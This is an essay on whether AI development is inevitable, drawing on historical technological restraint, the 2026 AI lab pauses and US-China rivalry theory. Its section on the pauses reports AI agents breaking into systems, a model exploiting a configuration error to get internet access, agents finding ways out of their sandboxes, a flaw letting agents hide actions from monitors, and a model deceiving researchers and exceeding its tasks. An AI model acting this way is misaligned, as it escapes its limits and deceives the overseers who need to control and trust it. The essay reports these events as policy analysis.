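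Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people "barely" pursue any of the technologies open to them, and that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Nobody was trying to stop penicillin, and demand for such a drug was very high, since bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

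She also reports that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although this common bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat any economic pressure as unlimited and any temporary delay as worthless.

### Biological weapons, supersonic airliners and cloned babies

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. His advisers had told him that such weapons were unreliable and added little for a country that had nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but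 provided no inspectors.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then broke it for well over a decade, secretly expanding its own programme. Much of the work went through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. American officials suspected the violations by 1980 and still didn't rebuild their own arsenal. They had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so they didn't need to match the Soviet biological weapons.

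The United States abandoned its supersonic airliner for reasons that had less to do with danger. President Kennedy announced the project in June 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde, and the government planned to pay most of the development cost. Opponents objected to the expense, the sonic boom, the noise around airports and possible damage to the ozone layer. Supporters warned that foreigners would take the market. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding, the Senate by 51 to 46.

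Britain, France and the Soviet Union did go ahead with supersonic airliners, but they gained little from them. Only British Airways and Air France put Concorde into regular service, with fourteen aircraft between them, and they retired it in 2003. The Soviet airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Meanwhile, Boeing sold hundreds of its slower 747s.

Some people once called human cloning inevitable, but nobody has yet produced a credible human clone. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and President Clinton then barred federal funding for human cloning. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, looked back at predictions in the technology magazine *WIRED*. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote there that human cloning was inevitable, because if he didn't do it someone else would. *WIRED* predicted in a February 2001 cover story that someone would clone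 a human within twelve months. The president of one cloning company thought someone already had, since it was "too bloody easy". His company closed a couple of years later.

Karpf blames a mistaken picture of science, in which a lone genius breaks the rules in secret. It took 277 tries to clone Dolly the sheep. A team secretly trying to clone a human would have had to work without public money and lie to its university and ethics board through hundreds of failures, with every member risking a career. This explains well why nobody did it quickly, but cloning was also harder than *WIRED* supposed. Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method only in 2018, so human cloning may not have been within reach in 2001.

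Heritable gene editing was within reach by November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to protect them from HIV. Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him, because the editing might have caused other changes that the girls could pass on, and because doctors had safer ways to prevent infection. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

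Grace finds it striking that countries hold back from altering human genes without any explicit agreement between them, even though doing so might make them more competitive. But many European countries have one, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, which China and the United States have not joined. The norm may be weakening. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

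### Did they only refuse what they didn't want?

A determinist can object that Congress gave up an airliner that would have lost money and that hardly anyone wants a clone. To answer this objection, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for narrower cases, in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three cases it has investigated.

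| Technology resisted | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet on purpose) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic |

These are large sums, but most of the money wouldn't have gone to the people who held back. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason for doubt. Pfizer, for example, might not have earned much more by finishing its Covid vaccine two months sooner, because demand wasn't changing that fast.

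Of the three cases, geoengineering is the hardest to explain away. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year, and a large country would gain at least tens of billions, so it could benefit overall even if it paid for everything itself. Governments hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small, since most climate scientists and some environmental groups oppose such research. But the worst warming is still to come, and a government that rejects geoengineering in 2026 may accept it by 2050.

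A common problem with these cases is that many are only delays so far. American regulators ended the ban on strep A trials after about thirty years. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and President Trump ordered an end to that ban in 2025. But most people who want to slow AI down are asking for less than a thirty-year delay. Drug regulators delay nearly every new medicine by years while companies test it. The blog post *we can prevent progress* argues that the same arrangement would do perfectly well for AI, in reply to the objection that drug regulation doesn't count because its aim is safety and the slowness is only a side effect.

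The broken bans are more worrying. He Jiankui was one man, whose work produced three gene-edited children, and his government punished him, but no court could punish the Soviet government for its programme. The harm a violation does also depends on the technology. AI Impacts points out that two illegal nuclear power stations are roughly twice as bad as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everybody. If so, people would have to obey rules on AI better than they obey nuclear safety rules.

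Successful refusals are also hard to collect because they leave little evidence. Unlike the atomic bomb, a weapon that was never built is barely remembered, if at all. Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that this leads people to underestimate how common restraint is, and that they tend to assume the technology would never have worked when they do find a case. *No True Scotland*, also by Maas, describes a similar bias in archaeology. In the second century AD, the Kushans built wooden towers at Peshawar that were at least 400 feet high, far taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down and historians can only guess what they looked like.

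He is surely right that the record is incomplete, though nobody can count cases that left no record. His list also has the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's. Without a count of the technologies that people could have turned down but accepted, even 160 solid cases wouldn't show how often restraint succeeds.

### Which cases resemble AI?

We can learn more about AI from a refusal if the rejected technology offered similar power and profit, and if rivals found it about as hard to check on each other. The ratings below are rough.

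| Technology | Military value | Profit for whoever builds it | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Modest for a nuclear power | None | Hard, since ordinary laboratories look similar |
| Supersonic airliner | Little | Probably a loss | Easy |
| Cloning and gene editing of babies | Little | Small so far | Hard |
| Geoengineering | Little | Small for a company, large for a country | Easy on a large scale |
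| Nuclear weapons | Very high | None | Fairly easy, with inspectors |
| Advanced AI | Probably very high | Very high | Data centres are easy to find, but their use is hard to check |

Nuclear weapons come closest to AI in military value. Verfassungsblog counts between 31 and 38 national programmes that were started or considered, most of which governments gave up. Sweden had the scientists and industry to build a bomb but stopped in the 1960s. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990. If overwhelming military advantages made a technology irresistible, these countries would have kept going.

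But the countries that gave up were not the leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, and then used their influence to keep other countries from getting any. The nuclear record is therefore more encouraging about limiting a technology's spread than about preventing its invention. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because once a technology exists, people have the designs and can see the benefits. That sounds plausible, and it would favour stopping superintelligence before anyone builds it. But governments limited the spread of the bomb after failing to prevent its invention.

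None of these cases involved nearly as much profit as AI. Four American companies alone planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, and they expect to earn it back. In 2023, when AI Impacts said that people had resisted temptations far larger than the amount going into AI, that amount was roughly $100 billion a year. Maas adds in Verfassungsblog that past restraint was easier when a project needed many years of work before it produced anything to sell. Congress cancelled the supersonic airliner before Boeing had finished one, whereas AI companies sell each new model and use the money to build the next.

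AI is also harder to monitor than a reactor. Building a nuclear power plant soon attracts notice, but a data centre that is training an AI may look the same as one that is updating a search engine. Still, a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is easier to find than a secret germ laboratory. An agreement on AI would need some way to verify what the chips inside are doing, a kind of check that the Biological Weapons Convention never had for laboratories.

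### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work in 2026, and OpenAI did so twice. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

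In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

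OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their own enclosures. They found several, which OpenAI said it fixed. The company resumed the work on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The models no longer had internet access during training.

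The repairs may not be complete. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

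OpenAI also gave up a product, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, ahead of its planned October release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Nearly two months after the cancellation, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI is therefore training and selling its best models again.

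These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop, even briefly. OpenAI paused while it was raising money at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars, with Anthropic close behind or ahead. But OpenAI gave up little by pausing. Its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can do doubles every four months, a company that stopped all work for 25 days would lose about a fifth of a doubling, and OpenAI continued some of its work. Anthropic was also slowing some of its work during the summer, so OpenAI had less to fear from its closest rival.

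OpenAI's motives were also mixed. It said GPT-6.1 wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", which is a safety problem but also a commercial one, because customers won't pay for an assistant that does things they never asked for. A company can easily drop a bad product, but nobody has yet seen one give up a profitable and reliable model because it endangered the rest of the world.

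The closest match among Grace's examples is probably the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the halt with safety rules. Research resumed, and the biotechnology industry began the following year. The scientists had paused so that they could continue more safely, as OpenAI seems to have done.

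### Lovely and Borretti

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that the history of restraint proves people could do more than pause. In his newsletter Obsolete, he quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Lovely replies that it happens because people make deliberate choices under the influence of powerful forces, and that people have shaped those forces before. He concludes that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI". His argument is strong against the people he quotes who derive AGI from the second law of thermodynamics, because that law was equally true before computers existed.

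But Lovely's conclusion is that people could stop AGI. The cases above support that more strongly than they support any hope that people will, because none of the refused technologies offered both the military power of a bomb and the profits of a software company. The Hoover Institution has criticised Lovely on different grounds, arguing that talk of stopping AI sets up a misleading choice between machines and humans, because AI is already in wide use and people will decide its meaning through how they use it. This is fair about chatbots, but Lovely wants to stop AGI, which doesn't exist yet.

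In *On Inevitability*, the blogger Fernando Borretti (2026) complains that the word "inevitable" sets no time limit, and almost anything will happen eventually. People then slide from "machines will surpass us within a million years" to "so we should build them now", which he compares to reasoning that since he will die someday, he may as well die today. He would rather people specified a number of years, for example by calling superintelligence "10-inevitable".

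Borretti thinks even that claim is false, mainly because so few people can do the work. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in San Francisco, spending hundreds of billions of dollars and hiring the same small group of researchers from each other. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, and even North Korea built them, while only the United States and China are in the AI race. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. Google could also be counted as a frontier company, but his argument would hold even if there were five or ten.

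He gives two answers to the argument that superintelligence is too valuable to pass up. One is that people wouldn't receive the benefits, because machines far more capable than us would take over the economy and eventually crush us. Grace similarly argues that an AI likely to destroy its makers is worth no more to them than a useless machine. This argument persuades only builders who believe they would lose control. The builders who need persuading are those who expect to keep it, and they will still see an enormous prize.

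Borretti's other answer is that rich countries already stifle many valuable things with regulation. His main example is nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere". That is a large exaggeration, since France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and China is building dozens. Some countries refused nuclear power and others adopted it. This split did little harm to anyone's safety, but a similar split over superintelligence would not prevent it, because only one country needs to build it.

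He answers the claim that China will build it anyway by arguing that the Chinese have the same interest in not destroying themselves. He also rejects the idea that history is heading towards superintelligence. He says the trends people cite for it would fit other futures equally well, such as one in which people enhance their own minds, and that these futures can't all come true.

His most useful point may be about how the belief affects researchers. If they assume superintelligence will come, they look only for ways to make it safe, and they keep looking even where there may be none. He proposes preventing anyone from building it. The concentration he describes makes that more practical, since a government can regulate a few companies with giant data centres far more easily than thousands with small ones. However, he also says these companies have little political power to oppose regulation,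 which is doubtful for firms worth around a trillion dollars. A ban would also be harder to enforce in ten years, when chips are cheaper.

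## Are the United States and China bound to race for AI?

Washington can regulate American companies and Beijing can regulate Chinese ones, but no authority stands above both governments. Some scholars of international relations think this alone forces great powers to compete, whatever their leaders want. If they are right, the two countries' shared interest in survival won't help much, because each would still have to worry that the other was cheating on any agreement.

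### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer has made this argument most forcefully. He calls his theory offensive realism, and in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he builds it on five assumptions:

1. States live in anarchy, which here means only that there is no government above them.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
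3. No state can be certain what another intends, now or later.
4. Great powers want above all to survive.
5. They are rational, so they think about how to survive and how others will react.

Mearsheimer argues that these assumptions, none of which makes a state aggressive by itself, together lead great powers to fear each other, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can get. A state can't count on anyone to help if it is attacked, so it wants to be strong. It can't know how strong its rivals will be in twenty years, so it wants to be much stronger than they are now. Armies have trouble crossing oceans, so a state can realistically dominate only its own region, as the United States has dominated the Americas since about 1900. A state that achieves this then tries to stop any other state from dominating another region. In this way, two countries that only want to be safe can become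 enemies.

In *The Inevitable Rivalry*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs, Mearsheimer applied the theory to China. He expects China to build up its forces as it grows richer and try to push the Americans out of Asia, while the United States rallies China's neighbours to stop it. He thought a new cold war had already begun and was more likely than the first to turn into a shooting war, partly because a limited fight over Taiwan is easier to imagine than one in central Europe. He called the rivalry inevitable but did not say the same of war.

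The essay also contains some of the best evidence against its title. Mearsheimer says that for about twenty-five years after the Cold War, American presidents of both parties helped China grow by opening American markets to it and welcoming it into the World Trade Organization. He considers this a colossal blunder and thinks a tougher policy could have slowed China's rise. But if American leaders could ignore the logic of great-power politics for a generation, that logic doesn't determine what they do. Mearsheimer can answer that the United States was so strong after 1991 that it could make this mistake safely, and that competition returned once China was strong enough to matter. That is a fair reply, but a theory that allows for twenty-five years of mistakes can't show that two governments must race over the next five years.

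With AI, the fourth assumption, that states want above all to survive, also supports restraint as well as racing, because a state that wants to survive has reason to fear a weapon it can't control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the usual reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble the realists' reasons for expecting states to do so. More resources and a better chance of survival will help an AI achieve whatever goals it has. A realist who accepts this should see superintelligence as something like a new great power, with intentions even harder to read than China's.

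### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

Unlike Mearsheimer, who argues from theory, Graham Allison of Harvard argues from historical cases. He uses "Thucydides's Trap" to mean the danger when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. In *Destined for War* (2017), he lists sixteen such cases from the last 500 years, twelve of which ended in war, including Britain and Germany in 1914 and the United States and Japan in 1941. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunited Germany since 1990.

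Twelve out of sixteen is 75%, but sixteen is a small sample. If we treat the cases as independent draws, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of war runs from about 48% to 93%. With a true rate of 48%, we would see twelve or more wars in sixteen cases only about one time in forty, and with a true rate of 93% we would see twelve or fewer about as rarely. So the count is compatible with a coin toss and with near-certainty. (Even a coin toss would be terrifying, given what both countries could do to each other.)

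The interval is also valid only if Allison's cases are a fair sample, which is doubtful. His count has changed since 2012, when it was eleven wars in fifteen cases. He includes Germany after 1990, although it was an ally of Britain and France and had no nuclear weapons. But he leaves out Japan, another American ally without nuclear weapons, whose economy grew to more than 70% of the size of America's by 1995. Some people expected that rise to end badly, as in the 1991 American book *The Coming War with Japan*. Adding five peaceful cases like Japan's would lower the rate of war to 12 out of 21, or 57%.

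Deciding what counts as a war is also hard. Allison classifies the Cold War as peaceful, although Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. He counts Germany's war of 1939 and Japan's of 1941 as two cases, but they were parts of one world war and so are hardly independent.

The count also lacks a comparison group, like Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiple discoveries. France, the Habsburgs and the Ottomans spent much of the sixteenth century at war. To show that overtaking makes war more likely, one would need to know how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other.

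Both cases that began after 1945 ended without a war between the rivals. If four peaceful outcomes were scattered at random among sixteen cases, the chance that the last two would both be peaceful would be 4/16 × 3/15, or 5%. This is weak evidence that something changed, since anyone can find a pattern by choosing where to split a list. But nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, because a war between nuclear powers could destroy the winner. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the two recent cases may be a better guide to their rivalry than the fourteen older ones.

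China may no longer be rising relative to the United States. At market exchange rates, its economy reached about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 but was less than two-thirds the size by 2024. Adjusted for the cost of living, however, it overtook America's in the 2010s.

Thucydides may not have thought the war between Athens and Sparta was inevitable. In a popular English translation, he writes that the growth of Athenian power, and Sparta's fear of it, "made war inevitable", but the Greek is closer to "forced them into war". He also describes a debate at Sparta in 432 BC in which King Archidamus advised waiting and negotiating while Sparta prepared, but the assembly voted for war. The historian Donald Kagan argued in 1969 that Athenian power had not been growing in the years just before the war, and that better decisions could have prevented the war.

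Allison agrees that war isn't inevitable. He wrote his book as a warning, and he uses the four peaceful cases to look for ways to avoid war. In a 2015 speech in Seattle, Xi Jinping said there was no such thing as the Thucydides Trap, but that great powers could create one for themselves through repeated miscalculation.

### When is a rival's strength frightening?

Other scholars accept that states live in anarchy but deny that it always produces the same behaviour. They often start from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma can be severe or almost absent, depending on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive weapons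 from offensive ones. A fortress, for instance, is recognisably defensive because it can't be moved across a border.

| | Defenders have the advantage | Attackers have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones** | Very safe, because a state can protect itself without alarming anyone | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but aggression is tempting |
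| **States can't tell them apart** | Arms cause alarm, but everyone can still be fairly secure | Very dangerous, because a state must arm heavily and may want to strike early |

AI seems to belong in the bottom row. A system that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair them or a spy exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

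Analysts disagree about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Some worry that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence so good that nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. If he is right, neither country could use AI to conquer the other, and the security dilemma is much milder than people who talk of a decisive lead suppose. But a government might not want to rely on that, and even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make it quick to shoot in a crisis.

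Charles Glaser, another American realist, used Jervis's ideas to argue that realists should often be optimists. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), he pointed out that competition is risky too, because an arms build-up can frighten a rival into building more. A self-interested state may therefore do best by holding back, especially in ways that a greedy state would be unwilling to imitate, such as giving up weapons that are useful only for attack. In 2011 he applied the argument to China. The Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons make both countries very hard to conquer, so each can be safe without threatening the other. He saw Taiwan as the dangerous exception and suggested that the United States consider backing away from its commitment to the island.

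Since 2011, relations between the United States and China have looked more like Mearsheimer's forecast than Glaser's hopes, with disputes over tariffs, chips and the South China Sea. This is consistent with Glaser's argument, which was only that the two countries could avoid intense competition. But it suggests that a mild security dilemma isn't enough to prevent such competition if leaders don't believe the dilemma is mild.

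Alexander Wendt thinks beliefs of this kind matter even more than the weapons do. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he argued that the lack of a world government doesn't determine whether states treat each other as enemies, rivals or friends. They learn that from how they behave towards one another. He later gave the example that 500 British nuclear weapons worry Americans less than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a longtime ally.

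On Wendt's account, two countries that expect a race will each take precautions that look to the other like racing, and both will feel that events have proved them right. That is a plausible description of the last ten years. The rivalry is still hard to end, because an American president can't verify that Chinese leaders have changed their minds (Mearsheimer's third assumption), and one friendly summit won't undo decades of suspicion. Wendt also made his own claim of inevitability in a 2003 article, *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, where he guessed that a world state would arrive within a century or two.

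### From rivalry to superintelligence to war

Even if Mearsheimer is right that the United States and China must be rivals, it doesn't follow that they must have an AI race, in which each government tries to get ahead and treats the other's progress as its own loss. Rivals choose where to compete, as the United States did in 1971 when Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner even though the Soviet Union was building one. A race is more likely in AI than in airliners because AI has so many military and commercial uses, and the two countries are probably in one by this definition.

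A race to superintelligence is a narrower thing. Two governments could compete over drones, factory robots and office software for decades without either one sprinting towards superintelligence. To think a sprint worthwhile, leaders need to believe what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the "dominance doctrine". It has roughly four steps:

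1. AI takes over AI research, so progress speeds up and the leader's advantage grows by itself until nobody can catch up.
2. The leader uses its AI to invent new weapons and defences, such as huge drone swarms or a shield against nuclear missiles.
3. It can then disarm its rivals cheaply, or threaten to, and stop their AI programmes for good.
4. All this time, its AI does what it is told.

Each step could fail. If a new discovery spreads within months through spies, published papers and departing employees, the leader's advantage may never grow very large. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the third step fails. Amadori and colleagues place the main disagreement with the "extinction doctrine" at the fourth step. Supporters of that doctrine also expect superintelligence soon but think people will lose control of it, in which case neither country wins. Amadori and colleagues also describe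 a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will do much of people's work without overturning the balance of power. If that is correct, the country in second place loses some money and influence, as Britain did when Germany overtook its chemical industry, but keeps its independence.

The structure of world politics can't produce a race to superintelligence on its own. Leaders must also hold a certain belief about technology, and they may not. Even if leaders in both countries hold it, whether each country should keep going if the other stops depends on what each stands to gain and lose. Game theorists study this with payoff models.

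A government that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack first, as states have sometimes done. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the other side's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues would be less confident if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which the United States and China might fight over anyway.

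### Is China racing?

The American government says it is in a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes his administration's 2025 action plan as treating AI like a contest "with a single finish line and a single victor".

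Chinese plans read differently. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting people to use AI. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and businesses can help meet those targets with existing software.

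In *The most dangerous fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). American AI companies are prominent among these actors and have their own reasons for promoting the story. But Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

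Rendall and colleagues reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in October 2026. They say China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. Secrecy is useful evidence of whether countries are racing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he guessed correctly that they were working on a bomb. Alibaba and DeepSeek, by contrast, have released models for anyone to download.

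An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, written a month before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, argues that China is competing to spread AI through its economy and sell it cheaply abroad. Developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) says the United States is running sprints while China runs a marathon. He thinks Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does, but that it does not intend to slow down just because American companies fear their own AI systems.

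Spending is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Bank of America estimated that the Chinese state and companies would together spend $84 billion to $98 billion on AI in 2025. The four largest American technology companies made about $410 billion in capital investments that year, over four times as much. But American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, so a shortage of chips, rather than a lack of ambition, could explain China's lower spending.

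China's chip purchases may be better evidence. The United States now lets Nvidia sell China the H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought the Chinese were trying to build up their own chip industry instead, and were probably many years behind. If Beijing expected that whoever built superintelligence first would rule the world within a few years, it would surely buy every H200 it could. It seems more worried about depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

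There is serious evidence on the other side:

- In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of AGI. Beijing's city government published measures to promote it the following month.
- Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective, and DeepSeek's founder has described his goal in the same way.
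- American newspapers reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In 2026 Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Both look like steps towards the tight controls that Rendall and colleagues don't yet see.
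- China's armed forces want AI that lets them decide faster than an enemy, the Atlantic Council's Kitsch Liao told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
- The Cipher Brief puts the best Chinese models only two or three months behind the American ones. A country so close could start sprinting late and still be a contender.

Alibaba's aims aren't those of the Chinese state, but OpenAI's aims aren't those of the American state either, and few people hesitate to say that America is racing. Both countries have companies that want to build AGI, while only the American government has publicly made winning the race its aim.

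China is clearly competing hard over AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence. This could change quickly, and a secret programme might leave little trace. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may start to race because Americans keep insisting that it already is.

### Talks between the rivals

The two governments have also discussed AI. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but TAG24 reports that little further cooperation followed. After Trump's visit in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

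China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries would also set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

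The United States and China described their new AI safety channel differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days later, a Chinese spokesman was still calling it an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he described it as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. In the American account, two superpowers manage a dangerous technology between themselves, while in the Chinese one other countries also have a say.

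Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on November 10, he said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should have no illusions about their differences, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

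The incident channel would be complicated to set up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. An obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, which might mistake an accident for an attack if it had no warning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

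Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI "remains under human control".

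The agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is thin. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. It would also be hard to verify, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

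Mearsheimer would not find this surprising, because his theory allows rivals to cooperate when they give up little by doing so. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile then grew about tenfold by 1986. The hotline was still useful, and the two countries later signed treaties that limited their missiles and let each side inspect the other's. Inspections of data centres would be much better evidence against an inevitable race than a promise about drones, because a government that was secretly racing would find inspections hard to accept.

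## If one side stops, must the other go on building?

Suppose inspectors confirmed that China had stopped all work towards superintelligence. Some Americans would want to stop as well, since they would no longer have anyone to beat. Others would want to speed up, since the United States could now win easily. The two groups disagree about how much a country gains by racing alone. Whether either country can hold back without putting itself at a serious disadvantage depends largely on the size of that gain.

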